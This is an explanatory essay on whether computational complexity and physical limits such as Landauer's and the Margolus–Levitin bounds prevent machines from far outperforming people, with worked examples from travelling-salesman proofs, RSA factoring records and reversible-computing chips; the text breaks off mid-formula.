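# Whether physical limits on computation stop machines from solving hard problems better than people

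## The question and the ideas it rests on

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much work it takes to solve them. Physics also limits any device that does this work. Some writers have concluded from these two bodies of theory that computers may far outperform people on simple calculations but cannot pull far ahead on hard problems, because both face the same limits there.

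A person who did one addition a second, without sleep, would need eleven and a half days to add a million numbers. A laptop that does a billion additions a second would need a thousandth of a second. Doubling the length of the list doubles both times, so the laptop stays a billion times faster however long the list gets.

The second task is to find the shortest round trip through a thousand cities, which mathematicians call the travelling salesman problem. The obvious method is exhaustive search, which tries every possible order of the cities and keeps the shortest. A thousand cities allow about 2 × 10^2564 round trips, a 2 followed by 2,564 zeros, and adding one more city multiplies that number by a thousand. If two machines both search this way and one is a thousand times faster, the fast one can handle only one more city in the time the slow one needs for a thousand.

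Exhaustive search is a poor method, and people often mistake the time it takes for the time the problem requires. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a *Washington Post* claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That is about right for a laptop that checks every route at a rate of a billion a second. But the university's *More Tours of South Korea* reports that William Cook and colleagues found the shortest walking route round 2,141 bars in the city of Daejeon, and proved it was the shortest, in 66.75 seconds on a desktop computer.

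Their method finds the shortest tour without listing every tour. One program looks for a short tour with a heuristic, a method that usually gives good answers but doesn't guarantee them. Another computes a floor, a length that no tour can be shorter than. It first lets the traveller use fractions of roads, which makes the puzzle quick for computers to solve, and then raises the floor by adding rules that every true tour obeys. If the floor stops rising, the program picks a road and considers the tours that use it separately from those that avoid it. Once the floor equals the length of the best tour found, that tour must be the shortest. Splitting into cases can bring back explosive growth, and nobody has a guarantee that it won't on some map of a thousand cities.

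The search and the proof can take very different amounts of time. For the 81,998 bars, the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* records that Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University had a tour within 0.1% of the shortest an hour after receiving the data. The whole project, most of it spent on the proof, took three months and roughly 44 years of processor time.

### Algorithms and the growth of their cost

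An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions for getting from a question to its answer, such as the steps of long division. Computer scientists measure how much computation an algorithm needs by counting its operations, which are elementary steps such as changing a bit or adding two numbers. In this theory, a problem is a family of cases called instances. One map of cities, for example, is an instance. Computer scientists write the size of an instance as n.

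For maps, n is the number of cities. For arithmetic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, n is the number of digits, not the number itself. The difference matters if one looks for a number's factors by dividing it by every smaller number in turn, because each extra decimal digit multiplies the work by ten. A number with only 60 binary digits can exceed the age of the universe in seconds.

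Instances of the same size can take very different amounts of work, so theorists usually count the operations for the worst case, the instance of each size that needs the most. They then ask how that count grows with n. Growth is polynomial if the count grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. It is exponential if n is in the exponent, as in 2^n, where every extra city or digit doubles the work. The factorial n!, which is 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × n, grows faster still, and exhaustive search over tours takes roughly that many operations.

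| n | n^2 | 2^n | n! |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | 3.6 million |
| 20 | 400 | 1.0 million | 2.4 × 10^18 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 3.0 × 10^64 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 9.3 × 10^157 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1.1 × 10^301 | 4.0 × 10^2567 |

Dividing these counts by a computer's speed gives the running time. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that headed the June 2026 ranking of the world's fastest, has a measured speed of 2.198 × 10^18 operations a second, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts No. 1* (2026). At n = 100, LineShine would need about 18,000 years to run an algorithm that takes 2^n operations. If the algorithm took only n^2 operations, a person with a pencil, doing one operation a second, could finish it in less than three hours.

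An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. LineShine is about 18 orders of magnitude faster than that person, and the two algorithms are 26 orders of magnitude apart. So a better algorithm can speed up a computation more than any machine can, but often nobody knows whether a better one exists.

In 1962, for example, the mathematician Richard Bellman reduced the number of operations needed to find the shortest tour of n cities from about n! to about 2^n × n^2. His algorithm finds the shortest way through each small group of cities, stores it, and uses the stored answers to solve larger groups without repeating calculations. For 22 cities this takes about two billion operations, or two seconds on the laptop that would need a thousand years to try every tour. For a thousand cities it takes about 10^307 operations, which is still far too many to carry out.

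Typical instances can take much less time than any of these formulas suggest. Hoos and Stützle (2014), in *On the Empirical Scaling of Run-time for Finding Optimal Solutions*, timed Concorde, the solver used for the Korean proofs, on thousands of maps with randomly scattered cities. The median time was roughly 0.21 × 1.24^√n seconds for n cities. Because of the square root in the exponent, this grows far more slowly than 2^n, though it eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. The measured median was just under an hour for 2,000 cities and about four days for 4,500. At the larger size, Concorde failed to finish 35 of the 100 maps, even with a time limit well beyond its longest successful run.

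Computer scientists commonly treat polynomial running time as feasible and exponential running time as infeasible, but this rule of thumb has known exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a running time of n^1000 is polynomial but impractical, while 2^(0.000001n) is exponential but practical at any ordinary input size. When n is one million, it equals 2.

Operations also use energy. Physicists measure energy in joules and power, the rate of energy use, in watts. One watt is one joule per second. LineShine runs on about 42.2 megawatts, according to the Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026). Dividing that by its speed gives about 19 trillionths of a joule per operation. In a year it can do about 7 × 10^25 operations. Doing more would take more power, more time or less energy per operation.

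### Three meanings of "hard"

A problem is computationally hard if the number of operations it needs on the worst instances has been proved to outgrow every fixed power of n, or does so as far as anyone knows. This definition applies to an infinite family of instances, so a single map of a thousand cities is neither hard nor easy in this sense, because its n is fixed. The tour problem is hard only as far as anyone knows. Nobody has found a polynomial algorithm for it, and the usual reason for thinking that none exists is an unproved conjecture that most experts believe.

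People also call a question hard when it is an open problem, one that nobody has answered yet. Whether Helsgaun's tour of the Korean bars could be shortened by even one second was an open problem for about two months, until the proof settled it. An open question can be about a computationally easy problem. For generations, mathematicians did not know whether a polynomial algorithm could tell prime numbers from the rest, until Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published one in 2004. A problem can also be computationally hard even though anyone can describe how to solve it by exhaustive search, because the search takes too long.

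Problems also differ in how hard people find them. People find it tedious to divide one twenty-digit number by another, which a machine does easily, but they recognise a friend's face without effort, which programmers struggled for decades to make machines do. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives a similar example, in which machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at marking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Erdil's explanation is that evolution has been improving sight and movement for a very long time, and arithmetic for hardly any. On this account, people misjudge how hard seeing is because they rate a task by how far the best performers stand above the average one, and nearly everyone sees well.

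An argument that switches between these meanings of "hard" doesn't prove its conclusion, and the switch is easy to miss. For example, "mathematics is hard for computers" could mean that the computation needed grows quickly with the size of the problem, that mathematics contains questions nobody has answered, or that people find mathematics exhausting.

### Three kinds of limit

"Limit" also has several meanings. A physical limit comes from the laws of nature and applies to anything made of matter, including brains. For instance, no signal travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, known as Landauer's limit.

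A mathematical limit holds whatever the device is made of. The best-known example is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve because it requires deciding, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Some problems also have a proven minimum number of operations needed to solve them. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* notes that the halting result doesn't apply to a program that may answer "don't know", and real tools for checking software do settle many individual cases.

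The limits that constrain machines today are engineering limits, which change over time. LineShine reached about 80% of its chips' theoretical top speed on its ranking test. Somebody also has to manufacture chips, install them and power them, and manufacturing is the realistic bottleneck for a machine trying to expand itself, according to the same forum post. A chip shortage might hold machines back for years, but it is not evidence of what they can do in principle.

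### The argument in four premises

Extra speed and extra capability are different things. A speed-up means doing the same operations in less time. Capability means which problems a solver can solve at all, and how well, within the time and resources it has. Superhuman performance, in turn, means doing a task better than the best people or teams, and not merely sooner or more cheaply. The argument grants machines the speed-up and denies them the rest. In its strongest form it runs like this:

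1. Every thinker, whether brain or machine, is a physical system with a finite budget of operations.
2. The cost of hard problems grows so fast with their size that a much larger budget buys only slightly larger instances.
3. No cleverer method gets round this growth.
4. The problems that matter are hard in this sense.

The conclusion is that machines can beat people only in speed, and only on simple problems.

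The argument needs all four premises. Without the third, a machine with better algorithms could do what a faster machine could not. Without the fourth, the limit might be real but affect only problems that nobody wants to solve. The second and third premises also need different evidence, because the second is arithmetic of the kind in the table and the third is a claim about every possible algorithm.

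Few writers defend the whole chain, but several hold parts of it. The technologist Ramez Naam has argued that the difficulty of designing better minds probably rises so steeply that runaway improvement would stall. Keith Adams, in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, expects hard problems to limit any artificial intelligence just as they limit people. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, holds that better heuristics don't change how fast the search grows, which is close to the third premise. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* supports the fourth with examples of computationally hard everyday problems, such as planning wedding seating and packing suitcases, though its author conceded to commenters that the limit is soft.

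David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, comes closest to the conclusion, but for a different reason. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he says that people's only hardware limits are speed and memory, and that people could add more of both. He reasons that a brain, like any general-purpose computer, can run any program, an argument that doesn't depend on how hard a problem is.

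On the other side, Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs the argument and rejects nearly every step. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* is blunter, and denies that complexity theory has any practical relevance to the limits of AI or people. The computer scientist Toby Walsh belongs to neither side. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he counts computational complexity among the reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will run away exponentially, but he also predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

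## What extra speed buys on easy and on hard problems

The argument's second premise is that being able to do many more operations lets a machine solve only slightly larger instances. This is true of some problems and badly wrong about others. Suppose the largest instance a machine can solve in a day has size n. A machine k times faster can do k times as many operations in a day, so it can solve an instance that requires k times as many. How much larger that instance is depends on how the number of operations required grows with instance size.

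Adding up a list of n numbers takes time proportional to n, so a machine k times as fast can add up a list k times as long in the same time. If a problem of size n takes n^2 steps, the size m that the faster machine can handle in that time satisfies m^2 = k × n^2, so m = √k × n. If it takes 2^n steps, then 2^m = k × 2^n, so m = n + log2 k, where log2 k is the number of doublings that turn 1 into k. A speed-up therefore multiplies the size of the problem a machine can solve in a given time when the number of steps is linear or quadratic, but only adds to it when the number is exponential.

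In the same running time, a million-fold speed-up lets a machine solve instances a million times larger if the number of operations grows in proportion to the instance size n, and a thousand times larger if it grows as n^2. If it grows as 2^n, the largest solvable instance is only about 20 units larger, because each added unit doubles the work and twenty doublings multiply it by 1,048,576. The table starts from 10^12 operations, which a laptop doing a billion a second completes in about 17 minutes.

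| Cost | New size after a k-fold speed-up | Largest n with 10^12 operations | Largest n at a million times the speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n | k × n | 10^12 | 10^18 |
| n^2 | √k × n | 1 million | 1 billion |
| n^3 | ∛k × n | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 2^n | n + log2 k | 39 | 59 |
| n! | no simple rule | 14 | 19 |

Gwern objects that efficient code and specialised chips can speed up a computation by several orders of magnitude, enough to multiply the size of the instance it can solve, and that nobody should call such a gain slight. That is right when the running time grows as n^2 or n^3, but not when it grows as 2^n, because going from n = 39 to n = 390 in the same time would take a speed-up of more than 10^105.

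For many practical problems, including the tour problem, solving time grows faster than n^2 but more slowly than 2^n. If the median time Hoos and Stützle measured for Concorde kept growing at the same rate well beyond their largest maps, a million-fold speed-up would raise the number of cities Concorde could handle in an hour from about 2,000 to about 12,000.

### The factoring records of 2026

Factoring a number means finding the smaller numbers that multiply to give it. With the best known methods, the number of steps needed to factor an n-digit number grows faster than any fixed power of n but more slowly than 2^n, though nobody has proved that it must grow this fast.

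Paderborn University's program *cuda-mpqs* factors numbers on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. It takes 40 minutes to factor one 100-digit number on a small 25-watt chip and 51 seconds on an H100, a chip for data centres, so the H100 is 47 times faster. A 155-digit number took about 700 hours of GPU time, roughly 49,000 times as long as the 100-digit number took on the H100. If the GPUs were comparable, a 47-fold speed-up lets the program factor numbers about 20 digits longer in the same time.

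People have since factored much larger numbers. RSA, an encryption system from 1977, gives each user a public key containing the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who recovers the primes can read the user's messages and forge their signature. According to Scientific American, a company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of such products in 1991 and offered cash prizes for factoring them.

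From 2020 the factoring record stood at 829 bits (binary digits). *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that the computation took 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is the work one processor core does in a year. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number and published its two prime factors in *RSA-896* (2026). Both had help from AI coding agents (Devin for Lu, Claude for Weis), which write, run and correct programs with little supervision. Weis ran the computation on idle GPUs, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

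Neither record needed a new algorithm. Lu's agents helped to move the slow parts of CADO-NFS, the free program behind the 2020 record, onto GPUs and to tune them, as Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports. Lu estimated that this made the longest step about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known version. Weis also used Claude to adapt existing software for GPUs, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

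CADO-NFS runs the number field sieve, the fastest known method for numbers this large on ordinary computers. Like several older methods, it looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to be factored. For example, if N is 91, 10^2 = 100 leaves a remainder of 9, which is 3^2. So 91 divides 10^2 − 3^2, which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), and the factors are 7 and 13. Nobody would find such a pair by luck for a large N, so the program first chooses polynomials that make the search efficient. It then sieves, collecting billions of numbers that break up into small primes, and finally uses linear algebra to find which of them multiply to give squares.

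Mathematicians estimate the cost of all this at about e^x operations, where

x = 1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)

and ln is the natural logarithm. For 829 bits, ln N is 829 × 0.6931, or 574.6, and x comes to 1.923 × 8.314 × 3.430 = 54.84. The estimate leaves out factors that affect the total, so it is more useful for comparing one size with another. The ratio between two costs is e raised to the difference between their values of x.

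| Size of N in bits | x | Work compared with 829 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 829 | 54.84 | 1 |
| 862 | 55.79 | 2.6 |
| 896 | 56.74 | 6.7 |
| 1,024 | 60.14 | 200 |
| 2,048 | 81.02 | 2.3 × 10^11 |

Going from 829 to 896 bits thus took roughly seven times the work, and going on to 1,024 would take thirty times more again. The recorded costs fit reasonably well. Lu's computation used about 13.5 GPU-years and Weis's about 30, which is 2.2 times as much, where the formula gives 2.6. Multiplying the 2,700 core-years of 2020 by 200 gives 540,000 core-years for a 1,024-bit key, and *Des chercheurs publient une nouvelle méthode pour casser les signatures RSA* puts that job at 500,000 to 1,000,000. (Its estimate probably rests on the same formula, so the agreement is a check on the arithmetic more than on the formula.)

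With the software and processors of 2020, the 862-bit number would have taken about 7,000 core-years, so each of Lu's GPUs did the work of roughly 500 of the old cores. Better chips and better code both contributed, but the published figures don't separate their effects. Despite this speedup, the record rose by only 67 bits, or 8%. A machine a million times faster could factor a number of about 1,480 bits in the time the 896-bit record took. Factoring a 2,048-bit number, the recommended minimum for RSA keys, would take about 35 billion times the work of the present record. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives the same figure.

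A faster machine helps a poor method even less. Factoring an n-bit number N by dividing it by every number up to its square root takes about 2^(n/2) divisions. A million-fold speed-up therefore lets this method factor numbers 40 bits longer in the same time, while the number field sieve, starting from 896 bits, gains nearly 600.

New ideas have also helped attackers more than these gains in speed. In 2026, researchers in San Diego and at the French institute Inria showed how to forge some RSA signatures without factoring the key. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* explains that the attacker needs temporary access to a device that will sign any number it receives, and has to query it billions of times. After that, the attacker can forge signatures without the device. For a 1,024-bit key, the preparation took 1,380 core-years, between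 1/720 and 1/360 of the estimate for factoring the key. Each new signature takes another 180 core-years. The researchers used neither GPUs nor AI. The attack solves a narrower problem than factoring, since most websites don't use RSA in this raw form.

AI agents at Google DeepMind then found a method 1,600 times better than the best known attack on 1,024-bit keys, according to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026). The method also forges signatures, and works if the attacker controls about half or more of the block of data to be signed. These agents improved the method itself, whereas Devin and Claude had mainly made a known method run faster.

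### Steps that don't get faster

A speed-up seldom applies to every part of a job, and in 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how much this limits the overall gain. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction p of the work runs k times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole job runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k) times faster.

Lu's computation took 643 GPU-days to choose the polynomials, 3,813 to sieve and 467 to do the linear algebra, according to Root.cz, so sieving made up 77% of the total. If Lu had made the sieving a million times faster and left the rest alone, the total would have fallen from 4,923 GPU-days to 1,110, making the whole computation 4.4 times faster.

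Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones. The linear algebra can't start until the sieving has produced enough numbers, however many GPUs are available. In some computations, every step needs the result of the one before. An example is squaring a number a billion times in a row, keeping only the remainder on division by N each time. Nobody has found a shortcut that works without N's factors, so a million processors would finish hardly any sooner than one. A processor with a faster clock would finish sooner, but signal delays limit how fast the clock can run.

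Thinking machines would face the same problem whenever they had to wait for the outside world. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people. Transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire about a hundred times a second, and the calculation allows a thousand switches in a row for each firing. It leaves out the work of determining whether a neuron fires, which according to the page probably takes no more than a thousand steps either, though this isn't settled. If the 10,000 figure is right, a research project with five years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments would need less than five hours of thinking but still a year of waiting, so it would finish in about a sixth of the time.

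### Faster minds and better minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes three ways a mind could far surpass people. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists now across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The argument about limits depends on the distinction between speed and quality.

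One way to distinguish an advantage in speed from one in quality is to give the slower mind more time. The machine's advantage was speed if a person with k times as long would do as well, and quality if no amount of time would be enough.

In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would pass in about nine hours, and it is hard to believe that the dog would end up with a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. The dog is missing an idea and has no way of arriving at it. Vinge allowed that rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give a different result. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter also compares people with dogs, and points out that people are more intelligent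 than dogs without being faster.

David Deutsch relies on the kind of reasoning that says people lack only speed and memory. Gwern challenges it by imagining an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years. On that reasoning, the ant could perhaps come to understand human civilisation. Gwern answers that no such ant will ever exist, and that if it did, the understanding would be in the notebooks and not in the ant. Somebody would also have had to set the ant up to use the notebooks well.

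Deutsch's case is stronger for people, because they can follow written instructions. But a person working by hand at one operation a second would need about 30 billion years to do what the supercomputer LineShine does in half a second. So even if the difference is only one of speed, it can put a result permanently out of a person's reach.

A chess player who gets a year for every move is harder to classify. Tournament players have very roughly three minutes a move, so a year is about 175,000 times as long. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so each further turn that an exhaustive search looks ahead multiplies the work by about 35, and the extra time adds only between three and four turns. But a beginner could instead use the year for books and lessons, and be a much stronger player by the first move. By the test of giving more time, a good part of the gap between the beginner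 and a master would then count as speed, though anyone watching an ordinary game would call the master the better player.

A mind that can learn can use extra time to improve the quality of its thinking, up to the limit of what it is able to learn. Bostrom similarly argues that any of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two.

Hutter asks whether an observer could tell more speed from more intelligence, and imagines a society of minds that run as software on ever more powerful computers. If the extra power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see the activity quicken until they can't follow it. For a while they can record it and play it back slowly to give themselves more time. Hutter thinks they could understand what they saw if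 intelligence has an upper limit and people are not too far below it, but he considers the second condition unlikely. Eventually the activity would become too fast for their equipment to record. It might then look like noise, since perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who can't decode it.

The case closer to today's machines is a fast mind in a world that runs at its usual speed. Such a mind can think longer about each thing it observes, and Hutter expects it to make better decisions, up to some limit on what thought can extract from a given amount of information. Someone who sees only the decisions can't tell whether they came from longer thinking or better thinking, and Hutter concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is not easy to draw. Counting operations makes it easier to draw. If two programs give equally good answers and one needs far fewer operations,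 that one has the better method, whatever the speed of its chips.

Adding minds, as in Bostrom's collective superintelligence, is much like adding processors. If k searchers divide the candidates among themselves, they finish at most k times faster. When a search takes 2^n steps, that speed-up lets them increase n by at most log2 k in the same time. Amdahl's law further limits the speed-up if part of the work can't be shared. Hutter sees no clear link between how many people make a decision and how good it is.

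### Deadlines and rivals

When there is a deadline, extra speed can make a task possible. A program that takes 30 hours to calculate the weather 24 hours ahead finishes too late to forecast it. At twice the speed, it would finish nine hours early.

Speed also matters when a secret has to be kept for a limited time. Eisele gives the example of a company that sends a partner encrypted designs which must stay confidential for ten years. If a 1,024-bit RSA key protected them, a single GPU working at the pace of Weis's run would need about 900 years to factor the key, long after the confidentiality period ended. Weis's run took ten days, which implies that it used around 1,100 GPUs. That many could factor the key in about 300 days if the work divides up equally well at the larger key size.

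When a search takes polynomial time, extra speed can change what people are able to look for. Suppose an investigator compares every pair of fingerprints in a collection to find the two most similar. At one comparison a second, a collection of 1,000 takes nearly six days. At a million comparisons a second, a collection of a million takes the same time, and the investigator can find matches between cities whose files nobody could have compared by hand.

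Even small gains on exponential problems can decide a contest between rivals. Looking two turns further ahead leaves almost all of the full search of chess undone, but it can win the game. Hutter suggests that in a society of very advanced minds, a tiny difference in ability might likewise determine which of them survive, and offers an admittedly weak analogy to sports in which a split second separates the winner from everyone else. Extra speed helps a chess player find better moves, but in a patent race the faster firm may win everything just by finishing first, even if the slower firm could have solved the same problems.

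## Physical ceilings on energy, speed and memory

A machine can run a million times faster only if the laws of physics allow it. The main physical limits concern the heat a computer must release, the number of operations it can do per second and the number of bits it can store.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must release some heat whenever it erases a bit of information. The least it can release is

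kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, puts this at 2.87 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvins, the temperature of a warm room. At that price, one watt would pay for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures a second.

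Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whatever it held before, so nobody can tell from the bit afterwards which value it had. But the laws that govern atoms never let two different starting states of an isolated system end up the same, so the difference between the old 0 and the old 1 must survive somewhere. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd explains that if this difference doesn't move to another part of the memory, it goes into the microscopic motion of molecules.

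The molecules in the surroundings then have twice as many possible arrangements. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements, so doubling the number adds k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T must take in at least kT ln 2 of heat to gain that much entropy. The memory's own entropy falls by k ln 2, as *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited* (2013) sets out, so the total stays the same in a perfectly slow erasure.

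Many everyday operations lose information in this way. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example of addition, where a computer that keeps only the answer 4 no longer has a record of whether it added 2 + 2 or 1 + 3. Flipping a bit loses nothing, since a second flip restores it. According to Lloyd, only operations that lose information have to release kT ln 2 of energy, and the mathematician John von Neumann was wrong to speculate in the 1950s that every operation must.

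The amounts are so small that nobody measured them until about fifty years later. In 2012 the physicist Eric Lutz and colleagues reported an experiment with a glass bead about two thousandths of a millimetre wide, floating in water. A laser made two traps side by side, and the bead stood for 0 in one and 1 in the other. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier between the traps and pushed the bead into the same trap wherever it had started. Slower erasures released less heat, and the average heat levelled off close to kT ln 2.

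John Bechhoefer and colleagues later ran a more precise test, also with a small particle. As a control, they moved the particle in a similar way without erasing anything, and found that this could take almost no energy. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) lists further tests on tiny magnets, a single atom and superconducting circuits. Some experiments operate near the limit without testing it. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (2026), the researchers drove a bit back and forth continuously. They stress that this is not an erasure and that their method could not have measured the heat from an erasure.

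The limit is the heat released by an infinitely slow erasure. Any erasure that finishes in a finite time releases more, as *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (2025) explains. Practical erasures release much more, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025).

Physicists disagree about which operations Landauer's limit covers. Popular accounts often apply it to every irreversible operation, meaning any whose input can't be worked out from its output. *On the thermodynamical cost of some interpretations of quantum theory* (2017) gives the counterexample of replacing a bit with a random one. The old value is lost, but the bit still has two possible values, so the operation doesn't have to release heat. *The (absence of a) relationship between thermodynamic and logical reversibility*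 accepts Landauer's figure for erasure but rejects the general rule, and *Generalising Landauer's Principle* derives a version that doesn't mention irreversibility.

*Critical Remarks on Landauer's principle of erasure-dissipation* (2014) goes further, building on objections by Porod and Norton. It argues that a bit in a working computer has a definite value, not a random one, so its entropy is zero both before and after erasure, and there is no entropy to push into the surroundings. On this view, erasing a bit and writing one both release heat, and erasure has no special status.

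The usual reply is that an erasing circuit has to work the same way for either value. An engineer who knew that a bit held a 1 could design a circuit that turned it into a 0 using almost no energy, but the same circuit would turn a 0 into a 1. Bechhoefer's control experiment also counts against the critics, because moving the particle without erasing anything took less energy than erasing. If the critics were right, machines could no longer save heat by avoiding erasure.

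### Computing without erasing

A computer that never erases anything avoids Landauer's limit, but it needs operations that can run backwards. One is the Toffoli gate, which leaves the first two of its three bits unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as 1 only when the first two are both 1, so the gate computes their logical AND. Applying the gate again restores the original bits. Lloyd shows that Toffoli gates are enough to build every other logical operation.

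Reversible gates leave behind bits that the rest of the computation doesn't need, and a machine that can't erase them soon fills its memory. According to Quanta Magazine, this convinced Landauer that reversible computing was a dead end. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem. In his method, the machine runs the computation forwards, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the computation backwards, which returns all the leftover bits to their starting values. Erasing the answer later does release heat, but a computation with a trillion steps and a thousand-bit answer would need only a thousand erasures instead of a trillion.

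Running a computation forwards and then backwards takes twice as long as running it forwards only, and the machine has to keep a record of every step until it reverses. In 1989 Bennett showed how to trade time against memory. If a computation is divided into 1,024 equal stretches and the machine can store a checkpoint, a copy of its state, at the end of each, then keeping every checkpoint needs memory for 1,024 copies.

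Alternatively, the machine can compute to the midpoint, save a checkpoint there, continue to the end, and then run the first half backwards to clear the checkpoint. It handles each half in the same way, then each quarter, down to single stretches. In its simplest form, this scheme needs at most 11 checkpoints at once, but it runs 3^10 = 59,049 stretches in total, counting repeats, which is about 58 times as many as the ordinary computation. Other ways of dividing the work take less time but more memory.

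Correcting errors brings back some of the heat, because the machine has to erase its record of them. Lloyd puts the minimum heat at kT ln 2 for each erroneous bit.

Reversible machines also have to run slowly to save much energy. An ordinary chip represents a bit by the charge on a tiny capacitor. Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* that if C is the capacitance and V the voltage, charging the capacitor abruptly turns CV²/2 into heat, and discharging it to ground does the same again. In adiabatic operation, the voltage rises gradually, which avoids much of the first loss, and falls gradually, which returns energy to the supply. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a program for converting ordinary circuits into reversible ones, adds that the charge has no path back to the supply unless the circuit undoes its computation.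 So an ordinary circuit that erases a bit loses the whole energy of the switch, which is far more than kT ln 2.

According to *RENESIS*, the energy used per operation is roughly proportional to speed, so an operation taking ten times as long uses about a tenth of the energy. Suppose a reversible chip uses 100 watts at full speed. At half speed, each operation uses half the energy and the chip does half as many per second, so it draws 25 watts. Two chips running at half speed therefore match the original chip's output on 50 watts. This works for jobs that can be divided among many chips, including much of AI, but a job whose steps must run in order takes longer.

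Engineers at MIT built prototype reversible chips in the 1990s, but they didn't save energy in practice. Hannah Earley, who in 2022 calculated how a reversible computer's heat depends on its speed, co-founded Vaire Computing to build one commercially. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy in an August 2025 test than a regular chip doing the same computation. Ice River combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that gradually raises and lowers the voltage.

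Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* scores such chips by dividing the energy the logic uses in a cycle by the energy it loses as heat. An ordinary chip scores 1, a 30% saving gives a score of about 1.4, and a tenfold saving would need a score of 10. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had put most of its effort into the power supply of its first test chip and limited the logic to little more than adders and shift registers. She said the second chip would focus more on logic and move towards competitive performance, power use and chip area.

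The chip that Raghav and colleagues built in Edinburgh does better on a narrower job. It sorts eight-by-eight-pixel images of arrows into up, down, left and right with more than 95% accuracy, using 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than an equivalent conventional design. However, it runs at one megahertz, at most about a thousandth of an ordinary processor's clock speed, and it recycles energy without being fully reversible.

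In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* still described Vaire's hardware as a promising component that more demonstrators would have to follow. Reversible computing has thus moved beyond pure theory, but the energy savings so far are less than tenfold.

### Energy and the rate of operations

Landauer's limit concerns the energy a computer turns into heat. A separate limit caps a computer's speed based on the energy it contains, whether or not it uses any up.

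The first well-known version is Bremermann's limit. In 1962 Hans Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc², which gives the energy of a mass m, with Planck's constant h, which relates energy to frequency. This gave a maximum of mc²/h bits a second, or 1.36 × 10^50 for one kilogram. Lloyd notes that critics have faulted such derivations for misreading the uncertainty principle, the rule in quantum mechanics that relates energy to time. Landauer was scathing about such formulas. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) quotes his remark that anyone can write one on a napkin, and that the trouble starts when people publish them.

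In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved a version that doesn't have this flaw. Computing requires a physical system to pass from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the first. The Margolus–Levitin theorem sets a minimum time for such a change. If the system's average energy is E, counted from the lowest energy it can have, the change takes at least πħ/2E seconds, where ħ is h divided by 2π, or 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The system can therefore make at most

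2E/πħ

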